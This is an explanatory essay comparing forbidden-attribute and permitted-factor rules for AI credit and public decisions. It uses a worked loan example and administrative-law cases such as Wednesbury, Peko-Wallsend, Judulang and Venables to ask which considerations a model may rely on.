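# Specifying which considerations an AI decision-maker may rely on

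## What is the difference between forbidding attributes and specifying what may count?

Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies use artificial intelligence to make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. Most of the law that limits these decisions names certain characteristics, such as race, sex and religion, and forbids the decision-maker to treat people worse because of them. These characteristics are called protected attributes. The decision-maker may generally use anything the law does not name.

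A rule can instead state which facts may count and exclude the rest. Administrative law, which governs public officials, comes close to this when courts ask whether an official relied on matters relevant to the power they held. It must be clear what each kind of rule requires before anyone can say whether AI systems should be subject to rules of this second kind. The two are easy to confuse because they give the same answer in the most familiar cases.

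### A loan application

For example, a lender's AI system might process an application for a $5,000 loan. The file contains six facts about the applicant. She earns $38,000 a year, owes $9,000 on a car and a credit card, and has missed two payments in four years. Her bank statement shows a monthly donation to a mosque, which reveals her religion. She filled in the free-text box in all lower case, with a few typos. She applied from an Android phone, which the lender's website logged without asking her.

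Lenders do use facts such as a customer's phone and typing. *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018) examined 270,399 purchases at a German online furniture shop between October 2015 and December 2016. The shop shipped first and collected payment later, so each order amounted to a short loan. The study used ten facts that almost any website can log, including the customer's operating system, a habit of writing in lower case and a typing error in the email address. Together, these predicted default slightly better than a credit bureau's score. They ranked a random good payer above a random defaulter 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.3% for the bureau score and 50% for guessing. The difference in default rates between Apple and Android users was as large as that between customers with a median credit score and those at the 80th percentile. Approvals can also differ by device.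 *Fintech and Credit Scoring* found that an Indian lender's customers were 50% more likely to get the loan if they had an Apple device.

### How a model reaches a decision

The lender cannot observe whether the applicant will repay, so it has to infer this from features, which *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) describes as measured properties that correlate highly with the unobserved one. It does this with a machine-learning model, a mathematical formula with anywhere from a few dozen to billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers supply records of past loans, each with its features and known outcome, and a computer adjusts the numbers until the formula's predictions fit the outcomes as well as possible. Engineers don't have to specify which features matter. If Android users defaulted more often in the old records, training may well give phone type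 some influence on the predictions.

The trained formula estimates a new applicant's probability of default. In *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, Sargeant and Magnusson (2025) describe how the lender then chooses the action with the highest expected benefit, which in a yes-or-no case means applying a cut-off. Suppose the lender earns 100 dollars if the applicant repays and loses 900 if she defaults. Lending is profitable on average when 100(1 − p) > 900p, where p is the probability of default, so the cut-off is 10%. The German furniture shop also screened out customers above 10%. Any feature that can move an applicant's probability across the cut-off can change the lender's decision.

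Developers train a language model on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, and then train it further to follow instructions. The lender can give the model the whole application, without first turning it into a table of features, and instruct it to assess whether the applicant will repay. The model then generates a reply that ends in approval or refusal and may include written reasons. Every word of the application can affect the reply, so the mosque and the lower-case letters can influence the decision just as the income can. The developers may never have trained the model on this lender's loans. In that case, any link the model makes between typing habits and repayment comes from the developers' training data rather than the lender's own records.

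For either kind of model, let x be the application and f the whole procedure that turns it into a decision, including the cut-off, so f(x) is the decision. If a language model gives varying answers to the same application, f(x) can instead be the probability of approval.

### Considerations, reliance and proxies

A consideration is a fact or feature of a case that a decision-maker treats as counting for or against an outcome. Lawyers can ask a loan officer what she took into account, but for a model it helps to have a test that does not depend on asking. A decision relies on a factor if changing that factor alone can change the decision. A counterfactual pair, two versions of one case that differ in a single factor, tests for this. For example, two versions of a loan application might be identical except that one lists an Android phone and the other an iPhone. If the model approves one and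 refuses the other, the decision relied on the phone.

A model may still rely on an attribute even if changing it doesn't affect the decision for one applicant. Suppose a model approves everyone with a spotless repayment history, and otherwise approves only people with low debt and an iPhone. An applicant who has all three gets the loan, and would still get it with an Android phone. But for someone with low debt and one missed payment, the decision depends on the phone. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) defines terms for this. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of features that fixes the outcome however the others change. The applicant with all three has two sufficient reasons, her history alone, and her debt and phone together. A feature is relevant if it belongs to some sufficient reason and necessary if it belongs to all of them. Changing a necessary feature alone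 can therefore flip the decision, which is reliance in the single case. The paper also has a global notion, for features that the model uses to distinguish at least two cases. By that standard, the model relies on the phone even though the first applicant's decision does not. The rules below concern the model as a whole and have to hold for every possible application.

Whether a consideration may count is separate from its weight, which is how much it counts. A scoring system that deducts 40 points for a missed payment and 2 points for each thousand dollars of debt relies on both but gives them very different weights. A rule that only forbids attributes, or only specifies what may count, does not set weights.

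A proxy is a factor that correlates with another factor and so carries information about it. The phone is a proxy for income; Berg and colleagues cite earlier research in which owning an Apple device was one of the best predictors of being in the top quarter of earners. Ordinary loan data can also act as a proxy for protected attributes. Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, removed marital status from a set of Boston mortgage applications and predicted it from the remaining variables. The prediction scored 90% on the ranking measure above, and the same exercise for age scored 84%. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, require more than correlation before they call a practice "proxy discrimination". The practice must look neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group, and its usefulness to the firm must come at least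 partly from that disparity.

### The forbidden-attribute rule

A forbidden-attribute rule lists what must not count and leaves everything else open. Split the application into the protected attribute a and all the remaining facts z. The rule requires

f(a, z) = f(a′, z)

for every z and every pair of values a and a′. Gillis puts the same condition in words for lending: two people who are identical except for the input "race" must have the same predicted probability of default. The simplest way to comply is to withhold the attribute from the model, which *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) defines under the name "fairness through unawareness". The same paper points out the weakness that proxies create, since the remaining facts can contain information analogous to the attribute.

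The formula holds z fixed, so testing it on the applicant means changing her donation to a mosque into an equal donation to a hospice and altering nothing else. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) distinguishes barring an attribute as an input from a stricter condition, which requires that the decision stay the same, in expectation, if the person had belonged to a different group. If the applicant had belonged to a different religion, she might also have lived in another district and worked for another employer, so this condition limits the indirect effects of religion as well as the direct ones. Both requirements are defined in terms of the protected attribute, so neither restricts the use of a factor unconnected with it.

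American lending law contains a rule of this type. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* allows a creditor to "consider any information obtained" unless the creditor uses it to discriminate on a prohibited basis. The prohibited bases, as listed in the eCFR (the US government's online code of regulations), are race, color, national origin, religion, sex, age, marital status, income from public assistance, and the good-faith exercise of consumer credit rights. Until this year the regulation also contained an "effects test", which could make a neutral practice unlawful because of its unequal results. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), an amendment removed this test on 21 July 2026. Neutral criteria are now prohibited only where they function as proxies that someone designed or applied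 with the intention of favouring or disfavouring a protected group. This brings the regulation closer to the bare formula, but the change may not last, because two organisations sued over the amendment on 29 October, as reported by Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

### The permitted-factor rule

A permitted-factor rule states what may count and excludes everything else. Let r(x) be the part of the application that contains only the permitted factors. The rule requires that some function g exists for which

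f(x) = g(r(x)).

Under a rule that specifies what may count, two applications that agree on every permitted factor must receive the same decision, whatever else differs between them. For the loan, let the permitted factors r(x) be income, existing debt and repayment history. Prince and Schwarcz proposed such a scheme for insurance, in which firms may use only pre-approved variables. Gillis also distinguishes a pre-approved list from rules that exclude attributes or their proxies, since those rules allow every other input, but rejects both approaches and would have regulators test outcomes instead.

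The three factors in r(x) are a reasonable choice. Sargeant and Magnusson discuss a case before Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, in which a bank had refused a man credit for online purchases. The bank's scoring system awarded points for factors such as gender, first language, age and place of residence, and did not look into his income. The tribunal found discrimination and explained what a creditworthiness assessment should have examined, including income, debt, assets, credit history and employment.

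The formula doesn't restrict g, so a decision-maker may use a permitted factor but doesn't have to. A lender could ignore income and still comply. American law also allows this. Under the official commentary to the CFPB's rule, a creditor "need not consider income at all". The administrative-law doctrine, however, also requires officials to weigh certain matters.

The effect of the rule also depends on how the rule-maker describes the contents of r(x). Suppose the list names "credit score" instead of repayment history. The bureau score in the German study drew on sociodemographic data as well as past payments, and Berg and colleagues note that German bureaus may use gender and age. A model that used only that score would satisfy the formula, but its decisions would still vary with facts not on the list. Listing the underlying facts avoids this problem. However, income or debt could still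 act as a proxy for religion, and the rule would permit its use even then.

### Where the two rules part

Applied to the six facts, the rules give these results:

| Fact in the application | Forbidden-attribute rule | Permitted-factor rule |
|---|---|---|
| Income | may count | may count |
| Existing debt | may count | may count |
| Repayment history | may count | may count |
| Religion | may not count | may not count |
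| Writing style | may count | may not count |
| Type of phone | may count | may not count |

The two rules agree on religion and repayment history, but for different reasons. The forbidden-attribute rule excludes religion because it is on the list of forbidden attributes, and the permitted-factor rule excludes it because it is not on the list of permitted factors. As long as no protected attribute is among the permitted factors, any model that satisfies the permitted-factor rule also satisfies the forbidden-attribute rule. The converse does not hold, because a model may use an unlisted factor (one that the rule in force does not name), such as writing style or phone type. A forbidden-attribute rule allows unlisted factors, but a permitted-factor rule excludes them.

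Sargeant and Magnusson consider an algorithm that rejects an applicant for using an Android phone. They conclude that many would find this unfair but that it would be lawful in the United Kingdom, where neither spending habits nor poverty is a protected attribute. The American regulation bars creditors from considering whether a telephone listing exists in the applicant's name, but lets them consider whether her home has a telephone. It doesn't mention the make of the phone, so the general permission applies and creditors may consider it. The permitted-factor rule excludes the make of the phone even though it carries information about income, which is a permitted factor, so the lender must use the income figure instead.

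### Clerks, models and the number of unlisted factors

The choice of default makes only a modest difference when a clerk decides on a loan from a paper form. The form's designer chose each question, and the form may hold a dozen facts, most of them clearly relevant to repayment. If religion is removed, the remaining facts already look much like a list of permitted factors. The clerk may still react to an applicant's accent or clothes, but the file itself contains little that such a list would leave out.

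Lenders now use far more data than an application form provides. Gillis cites an American auto-loan company that was using 2,700 characteristics by 2019, up from a few, and the now-defunct lender Kreditech, which advertised 20,000 data points. A regulation that bars nine attributes leaves nearly all of the 2,700 open, while one that permits only three factors limits the company to those three even if it buys another thousand variables. Models also use features in combination, and 2,700 features form more than 3.6 million pairs, far more than a compliance department could examine one at a time.

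So the default determines what happens to factors the rule-maker never thought about. With a forbidden list, the rule-maker has to foresee the factors that should not count, and training can turn up ones that nobody would guess. These include shortcut features, which are patterns that predict the right answer in the training data without being part of what makes it right. The rule-maker who writes a permitted list has to foresee the useful factors instead. In the German data, adding the ten website facts to the bureau score raised the ranking measure from 68.3% to 73.6%, and the same facts worked about as well for customers who had no bureau score. A permitted list based on traditional credit criteria would have excluded these facts.

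No one can count the unlisted factors when a language model reads an applicant's free-text response, because the text isn't divided into fixed fields. For example, the model's answer might depend on her spelling, her tone, the length of her sentences or the order in which she mentions her debts.

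## How does administrative law decide what an official may consider?

Legislatures often give officials power in very general words, so courts have long had to rule on factors that no rule-maker listed. An Act might let a council attach whatever conditions it thinks fit to a licence, or let a minister approve a housing estate after considering everything material. The official then faces facts that nobody foresaw when the Act passed. Someone who loses out may complain that the official considered a fact that should not have counted, or overlooked one that should have.

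In England these complaints go to judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body has acted within the law. If it has not, the judge will usually set the decision aside and the body decides again, sometimes with the same result. On an appeal, by contrast, a court can substitute its own view of the right answer. Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* (2021), compares a court on judicial review to a referee, who penalises breaches of the rules but has no say in who deserved to win. One of the rules she lists is the relevant-considerations doctrine, which requires a public body to take account of all the right considerations and only those.

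Judges examine the considerations behind a decision and mostly leave the result alone, because Parliament gave the choice to the council or the minister. A judge who overturned a decision merely for being unwise would be taking over their job. But Parliament also gave the power for a purpose, and an official who uses it for an unconnected reason is doing something Parliament never authorised, even if the result looks sensible.

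### The Wednesbury cinema

The classic statement of the doctrine is in the Court of Appeal's decision in *Associated Provincial Picture Houses Ltd v Wednesbury Corporation* (1947). The Sunday Entertainments Act 1932 let local authorities license cinemas to open on Sundays, subject to any conditions they thought fit. Wednesbury's council licensed a cinema on condition that it admitted no children under fifteen on Sundays, with or without an adult. The owners asked the court to declare the condition unlawful, arguing that it was unreasonable and that the council should at least have let children in with their parents.

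Lord Greene gave the only full judgment. The Act put no limit on the conditions and provided no appeal, so he held that the court could interfere only if the council had broken the law. He described two duties that come with any discretion of this kind. The official must consider the matters that the statute requires, expressly or by implication, and must disregard matters that are irrelevant given the nature of the subject and the general meaning of the Act. Both duties apply even if the Act doesn't list these matters, in which case the court infers them from the rest of the Act.

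The owners relied on the word "unreasonable", which Lord Greene thought lawyers were using in two senses. In the loose sense, an official acts unreasonably by breaching either duty, as a school authority would if it dismissed a teacher for having red hair. In the strict sense, an authority acts unreasonably if its decision is so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have reached it, even if it considered only proper matters. Lord Greene accepted that a court could then step in, but said that proving such a case would take something overwhelming. Lawyers now call this strict sense *Wednesbury* unreasonableness, or irrationality.

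The condition passed both parts of the analysis. A council could clearly consider children's physical and moral health when licensing a cinema, and the owners' barrister did not suggest otherwise. For Lord Greene, that nearly settled the matter. Honest people disagreed about whether children should go to the cinema on Sundays, and Parliament had left that disagreement to the council. The owners lost because their case was nowhere near overwhelming.

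The owners had cited *Roberts v Hopwood* (1925), about a council that paid its lowest-grade workers at least £4 a week, to show that courts could strike down an unreasonable decision. As Lord Greene read the case, the council went wrong in how it chose the figure, because it applied some other principle without looking at the factors that normally determine a wage. On that reading, the court might have upheld the same £4 if the council had reached it by considering the work.

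Lord Greene also disagreed with a 1915 decision, *Theatre de Luxe v Gledhill*, in which the judges struck down a condition keeping young children out of cinemas after nine in the evening. They had seen no connection between children's health and the use of a building for showing films, which he thought was far too narrow a reading of the licensing power. The conditions in the two cases were much alike, but the outcomes differed because the judges took different views of what a cinema licence was for. The doctrine therefore leaves much to interpretation, even when everyone agrees on the rule.

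### Must, must not and may

In *Fewings* (1995), a case about a county council's ban on deer hunting on its own land, Lord Justice Simon Brown divided considerations into three kinds. Some are mandatory, because the statute clearly requires the official to have regard to them, either expressly or by implication. Others are prohibited, because the statute clearly rules them out, again expressly or by implication. The rest are optional, and the official may use them or not as he thinks right. Simon Brown was responding to a judge's reference to officials who take account of "all and only" the material considerations. That phrase, like Lord Greene's two duties, could suggest that every fact is either compulsory or forbidden.

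The UK Supreme Court adopted this scheme in *Friends of the Earth Ltd and others v Heathrow Airport Ltd* (2020), where the parties argued for all three answers about a single document, the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. In June 2018 the transport secretary had adopted a policy statement in favour of a third runway at Heathrow. The Planning Act 2008 required him to have regard to the desirability of mitigating climate change, so that was a mandatory consideration, but the Act did not mention the Paris Agreement. The government's lawyers first argued that the Act obliged him to ignore treaties it did not refer to, which would have made the agreement a prohibited consideration. As a fallback, they argued that he could choose whether to consider it. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, argued that he had to consider it, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

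The Supreme Court treated the treaty as an optional consideration, at least so far as Parliament had not written it into domestic law. It also found that the minister had not ignored the treaty, because he had taken into account Britain's own carbon targets, which already covered the country's obligations under it. His expert advisers had told him that this was enough for the time being, and the court thought it plainly rational to go no further.

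The court distinguished between never thinking of an optional consideration and thinking about it but giving it no weight. Either is lawful unless it is irrational, and officials have no duty to work through every factor that might conceivably be relevant and consciously reject it. The court found that the transport secretary had thought about the treaty but given no weight to anything in it beyond the domestic targets. It did not decide whether he would have broken the law by not thinking about the treaty at all.

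### When an optional consideration becomes compulsory

The exception for irrational omissions comes from *CREEDNZ v Governor General*, a 1981 New Zealand judgment that the Supreme Court quoted. Justice Cooke said that a decision is not invalid just because the official left out something that most people, including the judge, would have considered. But he allowed that some matters are "so obviously material" to a decision that Parliament cannot have meant the official to ignore them. English courts decide whether a matter is that obvious by applying the *Wednesbury* irrationality test, which asks whether any reasonable decision-maker could have left it out.

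The Court of Appeal's *Keep Chiswell Green v Secretary of State for Housing* (2025) shows how hard this test is to meet. Two developers wanted to build up to 721 homes in total on protected green belt land near St Albans. The planning inspector who held the public inquiry took into account an older study that had ranked the area as the most suitable in the district's green belt for release. Five weeks after the inquiry closed in May 2023, the council published a replacement study by the engineering firm Arup, which advised that releasing either site would harm the wider green belt. Nobody sent the new study to the inspector or the housing secretary, who later allowed both schemes. A residents' group argued that the housing secretary had overlooked an obviously material document.

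Some High Court judges had been asking whether new material might realistically have led to a different decision. Lord Justice Lewis rejected that test as too easy to meet. He wrote that the new matter "must be a gamechanger". The Arup study did not meet this standard because it concerned which land the council should release in its next local plan. The minister had to decide whether the need for housing outweighed the harm to the green belt, and he had already given that harm substantial weight. The council had commissioned the study and opposed both schemes, but it had not suggested that the minister read the study. The judge said that such silence from someone who knows about the material is a powerful sign that it is not essential.

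Courts sometimes find that a consideration was too important to ignore. In *Cumberlege* (2018), the minister had approved houses in one Sussex village after accepting that a local planning policy was out of date. About two months earlier, in a case from another village in the same district, he had accepted that the same policy was up to date. No one pointed out the contradiction to him, but the court still quashed the approval because no reasonable minister would have ignored his own recent decision on the point.

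A claimant therefore cannot succeed just by showing that the official missed a useful fact. Proving that a public body's AI system left out a fact that would have improved its predictions would not be enough either.

### Working out the list from the statute

Courts still need a method for deciding what a statute requires or rules out by implication. The High Court of Australia set one out in 1986, in a dispute over uranium. The *Federal Law Review* case note *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd* gives the background. Under the Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Act 1976, a commissioner hears claims to traditional land and reports to the minister, who decides whether to grant it. The mining company Peko had found a rich deposit called Ranger 68, but at the hearing its witness gave vague answers that put the deposit in the wrong place. The commissioner recommended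 a grant that included the true location, and he understated the harm to Peko because he didn't know the deposit was there. Peko then told the minister where it was. After two changes of minister, officials prepared a summary of outstanding claims that did not mention Ranger 68, and the new minister relied on that summary when he approved the grant.

The section giving the minister his power listed no considerations. Justice Mason held that where a discretion looks unlimited, an official may consider any factor, except where the "subject matter, scope and purpose" of the statute imply a restriction. The same three things determine which factors the official must consider. Another section required the commissioner to comment on any detriment that a grant would cause to other people. Mason reasoned that Parliament would hardly have ordered this analysis unless it wanted the minister to take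 it into account, so the minister had to consider detriment. It followed that he had to use the most current information available, including Peko's correction. The court unanimously ruled against the minister.

Justice Brennan thought that considering detriment would have been mandatory even without the section on the commissioner's comments, because nobody should use a power without regard to the interests it is likely to affect. But the inference was less obvious than the unanimous result suggests. In a case four years earlier, Chief Justice Gibbs had read the same Act and concluded that the minister could consider these comments but did not have to.

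Mason set two limits on when courts may intervene. An official's failure to consider a mandatory factor doesn't invalidate the decision if the factor was too minor to have affected it. And unless the statute indicates otherwise, the official decides how much weight each consideration deserves. A judge who reweighed the factors would be deciding the case on its merits, which judicial review is supposed to avoid. Mason allowed a court to intervene where an official gave great weight to something trivial or no weight to something important, but he preferred to handle those cases under the unreasonableness test. The UK Supreme Court takes a similar approach to weight.

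American courts reach similar rules by applying a federal law that requires them to set aside arbitrary or capricious agency action. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court held that an agency normally fails this standard if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider or entirely overlooks an important aspect of the problem. The road safety agency had scrapped a rule requiring automatic seat belts or airbags in new cars because it doubted the belts would do much good. It had not considered requiring airbags alone, and the Court held the decision arbitrary. In *Judulang v Holder* (2011), the Court used the same standard to reject a test immigration officials applied in deportation cases.

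### Neither a permitted list nor a forbidden list

Suppose a statute lets a council make small loans to residents who are in urgent need and likely to repay, and requires it to consider their income and existing debts. The applicant from the earlier example applies with the same six facts in her file. Her income and debts are mandatory considerations. Her religion is a prohibited one, because equality law forbids relying on it and because it has nothing to do with need or repayment. Her repayment history is optional under the Act's wording, though a court might well call it obviously material.

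The Act doesn't mention her phone or her typing. A forbidden-attribute rule would let the council use these facts and a permitted-factor rule would not, but the relevant-considerations doctrine has no default either way. A court would have to decide whether the Act's purpose rules them out. If it doesn't, they are optional considerations.

Because that optional group is large, the doctrine does not work as a closed list. Two councils with identical powers could treat the same applicant differently because one of them took an optional factor into account, and both could be acting lawfully. An official who turned the optional factors into a rigid checklist might break a separate rule against fettering a discretion. But the doctrine can exclude more than a list of forbidden attributes would, since a court can rule out a factor that nobody thought to ban. Unlike either kind of list, it also requires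 officials to consider certain factors, which for the council include income and debt.

### Is a statistical feature a consideration?

Suppose the council uses a trained model that relies on the type of phone an applicant owns. The council's lawyer could argue that phone type is relevant because Parliament told the council to assess whether people will repay, and Berg and colleagues found in Germany that phone type predicts repayment. The applicant could answer that no official would dare write "you own an Android" in a refusal letter. The cases above do not settle this, because in all of them a person weighed the considerations. Cobbe (2019) wrote in *Administrative law and the machines of government* that there was no clear understanding of how English administrative law would apply to public decisions that use machine learning.

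Williams argues that when a model uses a factor, training has only picked up that the factor often goes along with the outcome. The model has not identified the factor as relevant in the way a person would. In her example, a marketing company used polling data to find the favourite brands of people on each side of the Brexit referendum, and HP Sauce came top among Leave voters. She asks whether, if some public decision could properly depend on how a person had voted, the authority's system could count purchases of HP Sauce. People expect a relevant consideration to have some causal bearing on the question, and by that standard the purchases look impermissible. Yet a system that used them might be more accurate than an official who did not. Williams does not claim to have the answer, but concludes that the law of relevance will have to become considerably more sophisticated.

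A 2017 post on the Oxford Law Blogs about American agencies takes a more relaxed view. It accepts that machine learning cannot support causal claims, but argues that existing American doctrine doesn't require them, and that officials can justify a choice by showing that it optimises a well-constructed, policy-relevant objective. The post concerns rulemaking, where an agency explains a general policy, so the argument does not automatically apply to the refusal of one person's loan. If it did, the only consideration would be the likelihood of repayment, and every feature in the model would merely be evidence of it.

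If features are treated as mere evidence, the doctrine has almost nothing to exclude. A council could use an applicant's surname or shoe size as long as it correlated with the outcome. Under Justice Mason's method, relevance depends on the subject matter, scope and purpose of the statute, not on the strength of a correlation. It seems more faithful to the cases to say that a feature is a consideration whenever the decision relies on it. One difficulty with this view is that a missed payment is also only a predictor of default. But an official can explain why a missed payment bears on whether someone will repay, and a court can test that explanation against the Act. With the phone, the only explanation may be that it correlated with default in the data. This is a difference of degree, and many features will fall in between.

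The legal idea of having regard to something is also hard to apply to models. The Supreme Court distinguishes between a minister who considers a treaty but gives it no weight and one who never considers it. In a trained model, the two cases look the same. If the council includes income as an input but training reduces its influence to zero, changing the income will never change the decision, and it would be hard to say that the model had regard to income in any useful sense. If the council complied with its duty at all, it did so through a person who examined the role of income and was satisfied with it.

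The person who chooses what a decision takes into account is not always the official who signs the letter. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, draw on English administrative law to argue that reviewers should examine the whole process around a model, from the decision to commission it, through the choice of training data, to the effects of its decisions. They point out that faults often start outside the model, for example in an organisation's purpose in using it or in its designers' assumptions. A court cannot tell whether a council considered something if nobody recorded it, and the paper warns of "unwitting opacity", which arises when the people responsible don't think to record these choices.

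Automation can also make considerations easier to see. Williams notes that someone who programs a system of explicit rules has to spell out criteria that an official might have applied without noticing, and that the labels on training data also record human choices that a court could examine. She thinks judges may defer less to public bodies as a result. She also insists that public authorities must make the policy choices about relevant factors themselves rather than leave them to a supplier. The Court of Appeal took a similar view in *Bridges* (2020), a case about live facial recognition in South Wales. The police had not properly checked the software for racial or sexual bias, partly because the manufacturer kept the details of its training data confidential. The court held that this confidentiality did not excuse the police from their own duty under equality law.

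Often an official makes the final decision and a model's score is one of the considerations. Williams argues that the score's relevance may depend on how good it is, but there are several ways to measure that. In her worked example, a system has to pick out 14 target items from a set of 23. It flags 7 items, of which 4 are targets, so it finds 29% of the targets, 57% of its alerts are correct, and it classifies 43% of all the items correctly. Whether such a score deserves attention depends on which errors matter most for the decision, and administrative law has no settled way of deciding which those are. Even with a factor as familiar as cost, Williams observes that courts sometimes let a public body take it into account and sometimes do not, and that the reason for the difference is not obvious.

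In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others*, the Australian uranium case, the court accepted that a minister cannot read every paper and may rely on a summary by his staff. But if the summary leaves out a significant fact that he has to consider, he has failed to consider it. The same reasoning should apply to a benefits officer who reads only a risk score, if the model behind the score never received a fact that the statute requires the officer to consider.

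The weight given to each consideration may be the hardest part of the doctrine to carry over to AI. Lord Greene left the merits to the council because Parliament had trusted the council's knowledge and experience. A trained model's weights often come from a private company, and perhaps no one at the council knows what they are. In that case, the usual reason for deference is much weaker. Williams suggests that courts might defer less where a system affects some group particularly badly, even if equality law doesn't protect that group.

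These rules apply to public bodies. No statute sets out why a bank may lend, so a court has no basis for working out which considerations are proper. Cobbe and colleagues want private firms as well as public bodies to keep records of the whole decision process, but they say expressly that they are not arguing for public-sector standards to apply to private firms. Before anyone could hold a private lender's model to relevant considerations, a legislature or regulator would have to state what the lending decision is for.

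## What have courts done with arbitrary criteria that were on no forbidden list?

Discrimination law would not help an applicant who was denied a loan because of her phone. But long before AI models existed, courts sometimes intervened when officials used criteria just as odd, even though those criteria had nothing to do with race, sex or religion. The courts' reasoning gives some idea of what a relevance test can add to a list of protected attributes, though the same test worked against women in two English cases from the 1920s.

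### Deportation by matching categories

Joel Judulang moved from the Philippines to the United States in 1974, aged eight, and lived there from then on as a lawful permanent resident. In 1988 he took part in a fight in which someone else shot and killed a person. He pleaded guilty to voluntary manslaughter and received a suspended sentence and probation. In 2005, after he pleaded guilty to theft, the government began to deport him for the manslaughter conviction. The US Supreme Court's *Judulang v. Holder* (2011) concerned whether he could ask to stay.

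American law had one list of crimes that could keep a non-citizen out of the country and another list of crimes that could get a non-citizen deported. A provision called section 212(c) let the Attorney General admit a long-term resident despite most of the crimes on the exclusion list. It did not mention deportation, but the Board of Immigration Appeals, the government's own tribunal, gradually extended it to residents facing deportation. Otherwise, the law could have treated two people with the same conviction differently depending on whether officials stopped them at the border or found them inside the country. Congress repealed the provision in 1996, but people who had pleaded guilty before then could still use it.

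When deciding whether to let such a resident in, the board considered factors such as the seriousness of the crime, evidence of rehabilitation, years of residence and the effect on the family. In deportation cases, the board first took the category of crimes under which the government had charged the person and checked whether any category on the exclusion list covered substantially the same crimes. If none did, the person could not apply for relief, even if his own crime was on both lists.

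The government had charged Judulang under the category "crime of violence". The most similar category on the exclusion list was "crimes involving moral turpitude", and voluntary manslaughter falls within both. But the violence category also includes simple assault, minor burglary and unauthorised use of a vehicle, which the moral turpitude category does not. The board therefore held that the categories did not match and that Judulang was ineligible. If he had been seeking entry with the same conviction, he could have applied.

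The Court ruled for him unanimously. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* (2011) points out that it relied on ordinary administrative-law principles. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that if the board had decided who could apply by flipping a coin, the Court would have reversed the policy "in an instant". An agency must rely on relevant factors, which here meant factors at least loosely connected to the purposes of immigration law or the proper working of the immigration system. Whether two categories contain the same crimes has no bearing on whether a particular man deserves to stay. The rule could even bar people from applying when their deportation category fitted entirely inside an exclusion category. The board had turned away people charged with sexually abusing a child because the exclusion category was much broader, and the seriousness of the crime played no part.

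Unlike a coin flip, the board's rule gave the same answer every time for the same charge. Kagan objected that this answer was unrelated to the question the board had to decide. An agency whose model relied on phone type could not meet that objection by showing that the model treats all Android users alike.

### The charging official's choice

Kagan found a second source of arbitrariness. The same conviction could fall within several deportation categories, only one of which had a match on the exclusion list, and an immigration official chose which to charge.

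Her example was a man who entered the country in 1984 and committed voluntary manslaughter in 1988. He could not apply for relief if an official charged him with a crime of violence, but he could if the official charged him with a crime of moral turpitude committed within five years of admission. The two versions of his case form a counterfactual pair in which only the charge differs, and his eligibility changes with it. The government gave the Court no reason to think that officials followed any scheme when they chose a charge, or that they had section 212(c) in mind.

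Lawyers could at least attack the matching rule, because it was a published policy. The choice of charge happened earlier, and a reviewer who checked only whether the board had applied its rule correctly would have missed it. Something similar could happen with a model if the staff who prepare the files code the same fact in different ways. Even if the model used only permitted factors, an applicant's result would still depend on which clerk entered her details.

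The government defended the rule on three grounds. It argued that the wording of section 212(c) called for a comparison of categories, but the Court replied that the section had never dealt with deportation. The government also relied on the rule's long history, but the Court found that the board had switched between methods for decades, and added that repeating an arbitrary method, such as flipping a coin, does not make it less arbitrary. Finally, the government said that comparing categories saved money because a few decisions could settle many cases. Kagan accepted that cost is often an important factor for an agency, but answered that flipping coins would save money too. An agency that had run a model cheaply for years would probably defend it with the last two arguments.

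The decision did not entitle Judulang to stay in the country, or even to apply for relief. The Court left open whether people facing deportation must have the same access to relief as people seeking entry, and the board remained free to limit eligibility on some other rational basis.

A list of protected attributes would not have excluded the board's rule. Everyone it affected was a non-citizen, and nobody alleged that it sorted them by race, sex or religion. The criterion came from comparing two parts of a statute, so it was not a characteristic of a person. A list of permitted factors limited to the crime, the person's record and family ties would have excluded the rule without anyone having to foresee it.

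### Petitions and newspaper coupons

In February 1993 two ten-year-old boys, Jon Venables and Robert Thompson, murdered a two-year-old, James Bulger. English law required the judge to sentence them to detention "during Her Majesty's pleasure", which has no fixed end. The Home Secretary, a government minister, then set the tariff, the minimum period they had to serve for punishment and deterrence. The boys challenged his figure, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided the case in *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex parte T* (1997), known as *Venables*.

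The trial judge had recommended eight years and said he would have recommended eighteen for adults. The Lord Chief Justice advised ten. The Home Secretary chose fifteen and explained in his letters that he had considered public concern about the case, as shown by petitions and other correspondence. About 278,300 people had signed a petition to keep the boys in detention for life, and nearly 6,000 had signed another asking for at least 25 years. Readers of a popular newspaper had sent in more than 20,000 coupons demanding a life tariff. Only 33 letters agreed with the judges or asked for less.

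Lord Goff held that the Home Secretary should not have counted this material. *Tariff element in sentences on child murderers wrong* (O'Hanlon, 1997) reports his reasoning that a minister who sets the punitive part of a sentence is doing much the same job as a judge and must observe the same limits. The minister may consider general public concern, for example about the need to punish a common type of crime, but not public clamour for the severe punishment of one offender. A majority of the judges agreed.

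The distinction is narrow, because both kinds of material are public opinion about punishment. A petition for longer sentences for all child murderers would presumably have been acceptable, even if the same people had signed it for the same reasons. So a rule-maker could not capture Lord Goff's ruling just by listing "public opinion" as a permitted or forbidden factor. The rule would have to describe what the opinion was about and how the minister used it.

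The Lords also found the tariff policy itself unlawful. The Home Secretary had applied his scheme for adult murderers to children, so he would not consider a child's progress and development until the tariff had run out. Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that the minister had to take the child's welfare into account in deciding from time to time how long the detention should last.

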